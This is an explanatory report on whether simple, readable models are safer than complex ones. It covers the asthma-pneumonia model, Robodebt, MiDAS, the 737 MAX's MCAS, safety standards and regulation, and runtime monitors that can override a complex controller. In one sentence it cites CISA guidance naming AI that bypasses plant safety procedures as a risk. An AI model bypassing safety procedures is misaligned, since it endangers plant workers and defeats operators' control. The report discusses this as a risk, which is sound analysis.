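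Researchers usually prove robustness instead. They take a photo that a person has labelled "pedestrian" and prove that the network's answer stays the same if each pixel changes slightly. This rules out some dangerous errors, since changes too small for people to see sometimes fool image networks. But the proof doesn't cover a photo of a different pedestrian, or of the same one a step further on. It also doesn't show that the network can tell pedestrians from anything else, since a network that labelled every image "pedestrian" would pass all of these checks.

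Bloomfield and Rushby also object that people need accurate perception rather than robustness. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown" at different times and never determined where she was heading. Proofs that each classifier tolerates small changes in its input would not have prevented this, because the failure was in how the software combined changing classifications over time.

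One way to work without the missing definition is to generate the images with a second network. In one of the competition's tests, a generator network receives a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces an image of a vehicle that far ahead. Another network estimates the distance from the image. Because the true distance is an input, a verifier can check whether the estimate is close enough. The best tools settled 20 of these 21 checks, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. But the proofs apply to the generator's images, and nobody has proved that a real camera produces only images like those.

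The requirement set for a simple model can be wrong too. The five-leaf tree provably never lowers its estimate of a patient's risk as breathing speeds up, but very slow breathing is also a sign of danger. The NEWS early warning score gives a patient the maximum of three points for eight breaths a minute or fewer. A patient whose breathing recovers from 6 to 14 breaths a minute should get a lower risk estimate, which the hospital's requirement forbids. The hospital should have limited the requirement to rates above about 12. The proof also assumes that the nurse counted the breaths correctly. Littlewood and Strigini point out that proofs concern a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

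Experience in aviation suggests that mistakes in the safety requirements matter more than errors in meeting them. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that its software met the safety requirements. Engineers achieved this mainly through code reviews, automated analysis and testing, with very little formal proof. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the failures that did occur to flawed requirements. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the makers had not dealt properly with the possibility that a single sensor might fail.

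## Does a readable model prevent harmful decisions?

Experts who read a model before anyone uses it can find dangerous errors that ordinary testing would miss. Readability helps people less when they are using the model, and in several experiments it made them slightly worse at noticing mistakes. Three of the most harmful automated systems of the past fifteen years followed rules that could be stated in a few sentences. In two of the three, someone inside the organisation had questioned the rule before it did any harm.

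### How asthma came to look protective

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tested whether machine learning could identify which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed. If a patient's predicted risk of death was low, doctors would treat them at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a method that produces if-then rules, and one of the rules was that pneumonia patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying.

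*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

Suppose 10% of patients without asthma die. With ordinary care, 15% of patients with asthma would die, but they receive intensive care, and only 6% die. The records contain the 6% rate, so a model fitted to them will associate asthma with low risk. A hospital that used this model to decide whom to send home would send home patients with asthma, withdrawing the treatment that had kept their risk low.

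Testing on new patients would not reveal the problem, because those patients had received the same care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) reports that the neural network was accurate on test data, but that the team decided not to use it. They assumed it contained the same pattern as the rules, and they knew several ways to remove that pattern, such as retraining without the asthma column. But they worried that the network might contain similar errors, perhaps about pregnant women, that nobody would think to look for. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also given asthma a negative weight, but they could correct that by changing one number.

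In 2015 Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with ten pairwise terms, the same type of model as the explainable boosting machine, to data on 14,199 patients from the original project. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns that the earlier project had missed. The team suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate showed a different problem. The records gave 91% of patients a heart rate of zero, which meant that the rate was normal or nobody had measured it.

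An expert can edit one term of such a model without changing the others. Each term adds to a score, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts the total into a risk. In the example above, an ordinary patient has a score of −2.2, or a 10% risk. If asthma contributes −0.5, an otherwise identical patient with asthma has a score of −2.7, or a 6% risk. Deleting the asthma term raises that patient's risk to 10%, and changing it to +0.5 raises the risk to 15%.

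The data can't show that +0.5 is the right value, because measuring it would mean withholding care from patients with asthma. Doctors would have to use other evidence to choose the value. Caruana and colleagues describe how to make these edits, but they don't report that any hospital used an edited model.

The team might also have found the asthma pattern in the neural network by changing each of its 46 inputs in turn and watching the prediction. That check would have been reasonable, but it can miss effects that appear only in certain combinations of inputs, whereas an additive model's curves and pairwise plots show the whole calculation. This advantage shrinks as the model grows, because few people would check thousands of terms. The same paper describes a model of hospital readmissions with 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. For each patient, the researchers displayed only the six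 terms that raised the risk the most, which is few enough for a doctor to check.

### Engineers and manholes

A readable model can also expose errors in the data. In 2007 Rudin began working with Con Edison, New York City's electricity company, to predict manhole fires and explosions. *Analytics for Power Grid Distribution Reliability in New York City* (Rudin, Ertekin and colleagues, 2014) describes the records the project had to use. Manhattan alone had 53,000 manholes and more than 220,000 cable records, and some of the company's data dated from the 1880s. Several departments kept their own cable records, and many databases did not identify which manhole a cable entered. The best source on past fires was a collection of tickets that dispatchers had typed in their own shorthand while directing repairs.

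Rudin reports that boosting and other complex methods predicted no better than logistic regression on these data. The larger gains came from correcting the data. Power engineers could read the regression, and their comments helped the team find errors and refine the question. For example, if a model rated manholes with very few cables as the most dangerous, an engineer might suspect that the database had matched the cables to the wrong manholes.

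Rudin concludes that interpretability can increase accuracy, because algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reprocessing the data led to significant improvements. This is plausible for records as messy as Con Edison's. But it is one team's account of its own work, and it includes no figure for the improvement and no comparison with a second team that tried to clean the same data using a black box.

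### A typing error in a parole score

According to Rudin, a parole board refused to release Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York, because a typing error led to a miscalculated COMPAS score. Rudin's 2019 paper cites a 2017 *New York Times* article by Rebecca Wexler for such wrongful denials of parole.

Staff enter 137 items by hand for each COMPAS survey. If they get each one wrong 1% of the time, the chance of at least one error is

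1 − 0.99¹³⁷ ≈ 75%

The three-rule CORELS list needs only age, sex and number of prior offences, so the same error rate would affect about 3% of cases. The 75% figure overstates how often errors would affect the risk score, since equivant, the company behind COMPAS, says the score doesn't use most of the items. Even so, a short form gives staff fewer chances to make a mistake.

A published formula would also make mistakes easier to contest. A prisoner with a scorecard can recalculate his score with the correct answer and show the parole board how much the error changed it. If the formula is secret, he can prove that an answer is wrong but not that it affected his score.

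Secrecy can also mislead judges. COMPAS doesn't factor in the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to weigh themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, but they would see the omission immediately if they had the formula.

### Do people use a readable model better?

The pneumonia researchers and the power engineers were looking for flaws, but most people use a model to make a decision, often quickly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether readability helps them. The final version appeared in 2021 and covers four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online in the United States.

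Participants estimated what apartments in Manhattan had sold for, with help from a linear model. Some saw a model with two inputs and others one with eight. Some saw the formula, while others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predictions, so any difference in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model. The two-input formula was

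price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, 1,250 people priced ten ordinary apartments and then two odd ones. One odd apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula values it at about $1.5 million, $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom. A sensible user should realise that this is far too high.

People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't.

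The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same results. In the third, people priced every apartment themselves before they saw the model, and those with a formula were no worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, people saw the model first again, and those with a formula were again worse at correcting it. That difference nearly disappeared when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the formula probably overloaded people with numbers, so they overlooked how unusual the apartment was.

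The effect is small, since the published test statistics imply that showing the formula explains only about 1% to 3% of the variation in how far people departed from the model on the three-bathroom apartment. The participants were lay people with little at stake, using one kind of model, and a doctor who has used the same scorecard for years may behave differently. Still, nothing in the four experiments suggests that seeing the formula helps people catch errors.

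The formula that distracted people pricing apartments did, however, help the researchers find its weakness. They could see that it put a high price on every extra bathroom, so they chose apartments with too many of them. They note that this would have been harder with a black box.

In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Andrew Bell and colleagues examined whether people find simple models easier to understand. They compared interpretable models and black boxes in two public-policy settings. They measured whether people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important input, and asked how well people thought they understood the model. The black boxes could be as easy to understand as the interpretable models. Bell and colleagues suggest that more information about a model may confuse its users.

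This seems to conflict with the apartment study, in which the short formula clearly helped people anticipate the model, but that benefit depended on the formula's length. In the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-input formula were worse at guessing its output than any other group, including those who saw no formula. A model of a type that researchers call interpretable can therefore still be too long for its users. Bell and colleagues' tests also don't measure whether an expert could find a rare but dangerous error, which was what mattered in the pneumonia case.

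Clinicians can miss a model's mistakes too. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for a diagnosis. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Seeing predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When images also showed which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower, which was not a significant improvement. These were post-hoc explanations of a black box, so the study doesn't show how clinicians would use a scorecard. But it does show that medical training is not enough to keep clinicians from being misled by a bad prediction, even when the explanation points to something irrelevant.

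Changing when people see a program's advice may help more than changing the model. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made users think before accepting a program's advice, for example by having them decide for themselves first. Users relied less on wrong advice with these designs than when the advice simply came with an explanation. They also liked the designs less, which could make it hard for a busy hospital to keep using them.

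### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. It began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016. Payments depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office usually had only a total for the year or for a period of employment. When that total didn't match what a person had reported, and the person didn't supply other evidence, the system assumed that they had earned the same amount in every fortnight of that period.

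The assumption that income is spread evenly over the year is correct for someone with steady earnings and wrong for most people with irregular work. Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, and earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the system calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. It bills her $5,850, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

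Staff had previously checked such cases with employers. Automation let the government increase its checks from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week, and leave people to find old payslips to prove they didn't owe the money. In 2021 a federal court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

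Anyone could have found the error by trying the rule on one made-up student, and some people did. According to the royal commission that investigated the scheme, government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging income this way would not comply with the law. In 2017, after newspapers had explained the method, a tribunal began to reject debts based on averaging. The government did not appeal, so the cases stayed out of court and out of public view. It continued to use averages as the sole basis for debts until November 2019.

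### MiDAS

Michigan introduced MiDAS, a system for handling unemployment claims, in October 2013. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with those of employers. If the two differed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS could find them guilty of fraud without staff reviewing the case.

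Fraud requires intent, and missing a message is not evidence of intent. MiDAS also sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, the same mistake Robodebt made. A man who earned a total of $6,500 in January and February and claimed benefits in March would appear to have earned $500 a week while unemployed.

The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, on top of repayment. Someone who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000 plus interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Michigan later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from the first 22 months. MiDAS had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. Staff had been involved in the other 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong.

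A reviewer with a flowchart of the system could have seen that it went from an unanswered message to a finding of fraud without any evidence of intent. But this error would have been easy to find even in a black box, because at an error rate of 85%, a check of 20 random cases would turn up 17 wrong ones on average.

### MCAS

MCAS was flight-control software designed to make the Boeing 737 MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose was high. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, and a sensor showed that the wing met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It moved the tail by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. If the pilots countered it, MCAS could start again five seconds after they stopped.

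The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. A faulty reading triggered MCAS again on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Finding the flaw in MCAS only required asking what it would do if its sensor was wrong. A Boeing engineer asked almost exactly this in a 2015 email, which a congressional committee later published, but Boeing kept the single sensor.

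The design had also become more dangerous during development. An early version acted only if a second type of sensor detected high acceleration, and it could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing removed the second condition and raised the limit. *The Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that the safety assessment Boeing sent to the US regulator still gave the old figure, so an inspector who read it would not have learned the actual limit. Pilots could not study the rule because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual.

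The repair was as easy to understand as the fault. The new version compares both sensors and does nothing if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

### From reading to acting

All three systems were simple, but the people they harmed could not easily see the rules. Michigan accused claimants without showing them the calculation, and the 737 MAX pilots didn't know that MCAS existed. A simple rule protects outsiders no better than a neural network if its owner keeps it hidden. Outsiders need to see the rule actually in use and the data it was applied to in their case.

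To spot a harmful rule, readers also need knowledge that the model doesn't contain. The asthma rule looked wrong only to people who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. A programmer without medical knowledge could have read it and missed the problem. People with the relevant knowledge can best review the model before anyone uses it, by checking unusual cases such as a student who works for half the year or a sensor that fails in flight. Daily users need different help, such as a warning when a case is unusual.

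Above all, someone must have the power to stop the system. The pneumonia team gave up its most accurate model over errors it only suspected. Australian officials went ahead with income averaging despite having received legal advice against it before the scheme began. A readable rule makes it much easier to prove that a system is wrong, but proof helps only if it reaches someone who can suspend the system and has a reason to do so. Michigan could have used such a check by sending a sample of fraud findings to an independent reviewer each month and collecting no money until the claimant had been able to respond.

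## What do safety standards and regulators require?

Few safety rules forbid deep learning. Most require evidence that is easier to produce for a short, fixed formula than for a neural network, and some exempt simple systems from part of this work. Almost no binding rules require developers to check whether a simpler method would be good enough. The exemptions may also cover crude decision rules that do serious harm.

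### Safety integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a protective system, such as a valve that closes when the pressure in a tank gets too high, working when it should. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The process, rail, car and other industries have their own versions.

Under IEC 61508, every safety function gets one of four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, lists the failure rates that each level allows:

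| Level | Chance of failing when needed (for functions needed less than once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (for functions needed more often or all the time) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every two years, and the shutdown valve fails in 1 of every 200 such events. The valve meets SIL 2, and the tank will rupture about once in 400 years instead of once every two years without the valve.

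Testing alone can't establish the lowest of these rates, so the SIL also determines how engineers must design and write the software. Lundteigen gives the example of safety controllers made by the engineering company ABB. Programmers who use ABB's text-based language for a safety function may not write loops, and may use one of its graphical languages only up to SIL 2. A small decision tree needs no loops, but programs that run neural networks normally depend on them.

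### What "not recommended" means

The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and experts describe its position on AI differently. Lundteigen writes that the standard does not permit AI. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by one of the chipmaker's engineers, says the standard is neutral on AI at SIL 1 and marks it "not recommended" at higher levels. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German commission on workplace safety standards, says the standard contains no usable information on AI.

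The wording of the entry explains much of the disagreement. The entry, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", appears in a list of techniques for designing software, so it covers AI that corrects faults in a running system. It doesn't directly address a neural network that decides when to close the valve. A developer can also still use a technique marked "not recommended", but has to justify it in the safety plan and get the assessor to agree.

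In practice, the rest of the standard is a bigger obstacle than this entry. According to Lundteigen, the standard expects safety software to be correctly specified, free from design faults, simple and predictable, all of which are hard to achieve with AI. A trained system's specification is only implicit in its training data, and nobody can review the system the way they would review ordinary code.

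These objections hardly apply to a small model, even one learned from data. Engineers can read a five-leaf decision tree, correct it, adopt it as the written specification and program it as five if-then rules. They can then treat it like any other safety software. They would still have to show that the rules are right for the plant, as they would for rules an expert wrote.

### Three classes of AI technology

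A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, suggests how AI could fit into safety systems. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The report sorts AI technology by how well engineers can show that it is safe:

| Class | Available evidence | Use in a safety function |
|---|---|---|
| I | Existing safety standards are enough | Possible under those standards |
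| II | Existing standards cover part of it, and extra methods can cover the rest | Possible with additional requirements |
| III | No known methods are enough | No accepted way to do it |

The software libraries that run a neural network can belong to Class I, but a deep learning model more likely belongs to Class II or III. A fixed five-leaf decision tree should qualify for Class I, since engineers can develop and review it with existing methods.

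The report also considers whether the AI makes decisions inside the safety function, helps engineers develop it, or affects it only from outside. For example, an AI controller outside the safety function might let the tank's pressure rise dangerously every year instead of every other year. Even with the same safety valve, the tank would then rupture about once in 200 years instead of once in 400. Class III technology is acceptable only where engineers have isolated it so well that it can't affect the safety function. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that engineers have long handled off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin in a similar way.

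An annex to the report assesses which software techniques in IEC 61508 work for AI. Most kinds of testing do. Coding standards suit the libraries but are very difficult to apply to the model itself. According to the annex, formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI application because only portions of such a large program can be analysed. That now looks too pessimistic for individual properties of some small networks, such as the collision-avoidance networks.

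The report also repeats an older principle from IEC 61508 that ranks ways of reducing risk. Designers should first make the equipment itself safe, then add protective devices, and only then rely on warnings to users. If a tank can withstand the highest pressure its pump can produce, it doesn't need a shutdown function for that pressure, whether AI-based or not.

### The next edition

The final vote on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on November 13, 2026, according to a listing for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), which still described the edition as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

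The draft scope, on BSI's page of the same title, uses the three classes. The standard will apply on its own to Class I technology, and with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440, which succeeds TR 5469, to Class II. For Class III, the draft covers only the hardware that runs the software. If the final text keeps this scope, developers will have a recognised way to use some neural networks in a safety function.

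The requirements depend on ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is taking longer than its developers expected. The part containing worked examples was still a committee draft in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. In a conference abstract, exida, a company that certifies safety equipment, asks whether the proposed methods are suitable or whether crucial ones are still missing.

BSI's draft also mentions an exemption that lets low-complexity systems skip some requirements. IEC 61508 defines these as systems in which engineers know how each component can fail and can fully determine what the system will do when one does. A typical example is a switch on a machine guard that cuts power to the motor through a relay. More complicated designs are still allowed, but the exemption makes simple ones cheaper.

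From January 20, 2027, the EU's new Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess a safety component before sale if it uses machine learning and has "self-evolving" behaviour. Makers of many conventional components can do the assessment themselves. The regulation doesn't make clear whether the requirement covers a model that stops learning before the machine is sold.

### Railways

Railway signalling often has to meet safety integrity level (SIL) 4, the highest level, so the railway software standard is stricter. EN 50128, which long governed this software in Europe, marked AI for fault correction as not recommended at every SIL. Its successor, EN 50716, lists AI and machine learning together and makes no recommendation for or against them for software below SIL 1.

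In April 2026, CENELEC, the European body responsible for the standard, circulated a draft amendment that adds guidance without changing any requirements (iTeh Standards, *Railway Applications*). It lists four problems that nobody can yet be confident of solving: ensuring that the training data are complete enough, verifying the trained software, checking that it has learned the right function, and dealing with deliberate attacks and with patterns that have no causal basis. The draft is more favorable to AI as a tool for developers, for example to draft test cases or compare test results with expected results.

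The draft describes machine learning as valuable where truth tables and Boolean logic can't fully express the requirements. Boolean logic is enough for much of signalling. For example, "Show green only if the track ahead is empty and the points are locked" is a Boolean rule, and engineers can check all four combinations of its two conditions. Recognising a person on the track from a camera fits the draft's description of where machine learning is valuable, but the four unsolved problems fully apply to that task.

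### Aircraft software

DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, also grades software by the consequences of failure. Software whose failure could be catastrophic is Level A and must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 at Level D, where a failure would have only minor effects.

The standard fits conventional code because developers can trace it to and from its requirements. They break each requirement into smaller ones until each is simple enough to program, and they must justify or remove any code they can't trace to a requirement, because it may do something nobody intended. A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights. One of the collision-avoidance networks has about 13,000 weights, and nobody can say which requirement any one of them serves or what its value should be.

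DO-178C also requires a check for code that the tests missed. At Level A, testers must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For "if the speed is low and the flaps are up", this takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. The check would immediately reveal an untested branch of a decision tree.

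The same coverage check reveals little about a neural network. The program that runs the network repeats one short calculation for every unit. A single input usually switches some units on and others off, so one test can exercise practically all of the code while billions of other possible inputs remain untested.

The European and US aviation authorities are both working on alternatives. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper that relies on "learning assurance", meaning evidence about the data, the training process and performance on new cases. The paper covers AI that assists people or works with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, EASA made its first proposal for formal rules and guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation.

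The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said in a 2024 roadmap that it plans to proceed step by step, starting with lower-risk uses to gain experience. It also distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service, which is harder to approve because it may have changed since inspectors examined it. Neither the concept paper nor the roadmap bans machine learning, but neither offers a complete method for certifying it for the most critical functions.

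### Industrial plants and nuclear power

Guidance for industrial plants comes closest to addressing whether AI is needed. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight other agencies in seven countries. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps and power stations. The guidance advises operators to consider whether an established method meets their needs before turning to a newer, more complex AI system. It also strongly advises against letting AI such as large language models make safety decisions in these plants.

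The risks that CISA's guidance names include models that gradually stop matching the plant and AI that bypasses safety procedures. A fixed pressure limit can also become outdated when a plant changes, but an engineer can see the number and update it. Operators are not required to follow the guidance.

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published a joint paper on AI in September 2024. They suggest judging each use by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does without a person. Software that helps staff search maintenance records would rank low on both, while software that controls a reactor would rank high. The regulators expect existing engineering principles, including backup systems and separation between systems, to still apply, partly because nobody can yet reliably estimate how often an AI component will fail. This paper too is advisory,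 and it doesn't rule out AI in safety functions.

### What the EU counts as AI

The EU's AI Act classifies some uses of AI in decisions about people as high-risk, including credit scoring, access to public benefits and the selection of job applicants. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records, and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but Parliament and the member states agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028.

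The duties apply only to systems that meet the Act's definition of AI, which requires a system to infer from its inputs how to produce an output. The Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. In February 2025, the European Commission issued non-binding guidelines that also exclude some basic statistical methods. Applied to the kinds of model in question here, the definition gives these results:

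| System | Does it count as AI? |
|---|---|
| A rule that a person wrote | No |
| A forecast that always repeats the past average | No |
| A scorecard based on logistic regression | Unclear |
| A three-rule list that CORELS learned from data | Probably |
| Boosted trees or a neural network | Yes |

It is unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under the Act. The guidelines mention it among established methods that can fall outside the definition, but lenders have used it for decades in credit scoring, which the Act lists as high-risk. Rule lists are also treated oddly, because the three rules that CORELS found would no longer count as AI if an official had written them, even though they would lead to the same decision about every defendant.

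If a system meets the Act's definition, the Act has no general requirement to try a simpler one. A bank that meets the Act's duties can use a neural network for credit scoring without reporting how well a scorecard would have done. Rudin's weaker proposal would add a requirement that sellers report this comparison.

### Reasons for doctors and borrowers

Two US rules favour models that people can follow, but don't ban others. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises doctors is not a medical device, so its maker doesn't need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that doctors can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but the condition is in the law.

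Software that analyses a medical image or a signal such as an EEG can't use the exemption, so a program that reads the EEG by itself needs clearance. A calculator that adds up the six 2HELPS2B items after a person has read the recording is more likely not to need clearance. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software for urgent decisions as a device, even if its reasoning was easy to follow, because doctors might not have time to review it. This could affect even a simple early warning score such as NEWS.

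This exemption assumes that doctors who can review a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. The experiments on apartment prices and chest X-rays cast doubt on this assumption, so the exemption is easier to defend as a reward for letting experts examine a model before it is used.

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the specific main reasons. Lenders can't just say that the applicant did not reach the required score. To find the reasons with a scorecard, a lender can compare the applicant's points on each item with the average among people who only just qualified, a method described in the official commentary.

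| Item | Applicant's points | Average of those who just qualified | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Income | 28 | 27 | None |

This hypothetical applicant would learn that the main reason was a short credit history, followed by existing debts. The same method works for an additive model. Boosted trees and tabular foundation models, however, do not give each input separate points to compare, so the lender needs a post-hoc explanation such as SHAP.

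In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency for consumer lending, warned that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons. It noted that lenders who use post-hoc explanations must be able to check the accuracy of those explanations, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. The warning was guidance, but the regulation itself requires lenders to give reasons. A lender may use a model like TabPFN-3 for its better ranking, but it must show that the reasons in its letters are the real ones.

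### Harmful systems that escape

Regulations that depend on a system's complexity can miss simple systems that do serious damage. Robodebt averaged people's incomes, and MiDAS treated unanswered messages as fraud. Both followed rules that people had written, so similar systems would probably not count as AI under the EU's AI Act. A benefits agency could avoid the Act's duties for high-risk systems by replacing a carefully tested model with a crude rule of this kind.

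The Act's ban on some forms of crime prediction has the same gap. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality. A police force that scored people by hand on a list of the same traits would not be using AI as the Act defines it.

Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, covers part of this gap. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have serious effects on a person, whether the computer uses a neural network or a simple formula. In 2023 the EU's highest court applied this restriction to credit scores that lenders rely on heavily. In 2025 it ruled that people are entitled to an understandable account of how such a decision used their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. A published scorecard would therefore still need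 an explanation in plain words.

The low-complexity exemption in IEC 61508 is safer than one based on how a system was made, because it applies only after engineers have established how every part can fail and what would happen as a result. For decisions about people, a regulator could likewise set the amount of scrutiny by the harm a wrong decision would do. A simple system would then take less work to approve only because its evidence is easier to produce.

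## Can a simple component keep a complex one safe?

A simple component can keep a complex one safe by monitoring it and taking over in time, if the danger is easy to measure and the system has a safe fallback. On F-16 fighters, such a system has saved at least 13 pilots. This is much harder where only a neural network can detect the danger, as on a busy street. A complex model can also help build a simple one, or handle only the cases that a simple one can't resolve.

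### The Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance is a design in which a simple, checked component watches a complex one and takes over when a safety limit is near. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described in 2001. (It has nothing to do with the simplex algorithm that Reluplex extends.)

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is slow, but engineers have proved that it sorts correctly. The other is fast but too complicated to verify. The fast program runs first, and it can only rearrange the items, not change, add or delete any. A short program then reads the result once to check that it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The final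 list is therefore always correct, whatever mistakes the fast program makes.

Checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting it. A steering command is harder to check, because often nobody can say whether it is the right one. The Simplex architecture therefore checks only whether the system could still recover afterwards:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the system could end up if it carries out the command.
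3. If the simple controller could still bring the system to safety from there, the command goes ahead.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is complex, while its backup uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747 and that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should fly the aircraft only in conditions where the backup could keep it stable.

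The backup has to be simple, not just different. According to Foo's summary of Sha's 2001 paper, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, dividing a budget among different versions of a program can make a system either more or less reliable. A simple, reliable core matters most.

### A car and a wall

A monitor has to check that the system can still avoid harm, not only that no harm has happened yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

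A car at speed v that brakes at a rate b needs a distance of v² / (2b) to stop. The monitor also has to allow for the time t until its next check, during which the complex controller might accelerate at the car's maximum rate, a:

distance needed = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / (2b)

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). It can accelerate at 2 m/s² and brake at 5 m/s², and the monitor checks every half second. Before the next check, the car could cover 10.25 metres and reach 21 m/s. It would then need another 44.1 metres to stop, for a total of 54.35 metres.

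If the wall is 60 metres away, the monitor leaves the complex controller in charge. In the worst case, the car is 49.75 metres from the wall at the next check. The formula now requires 59.15 metres, so the simple controller brakes, and the car stops 5.65 metres short of the wall.

The calculation uses only one fact about the complex controller, the maximum acceleration it can command, so the controller could be a short formula or a network with a billion weights. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the monitor therefore gets no harder as the complex controller grows, and that engineers don't have to repeat the work when they update that controller. Verifying the monitor instead avoids the main obstacle to verifying large networks directly.

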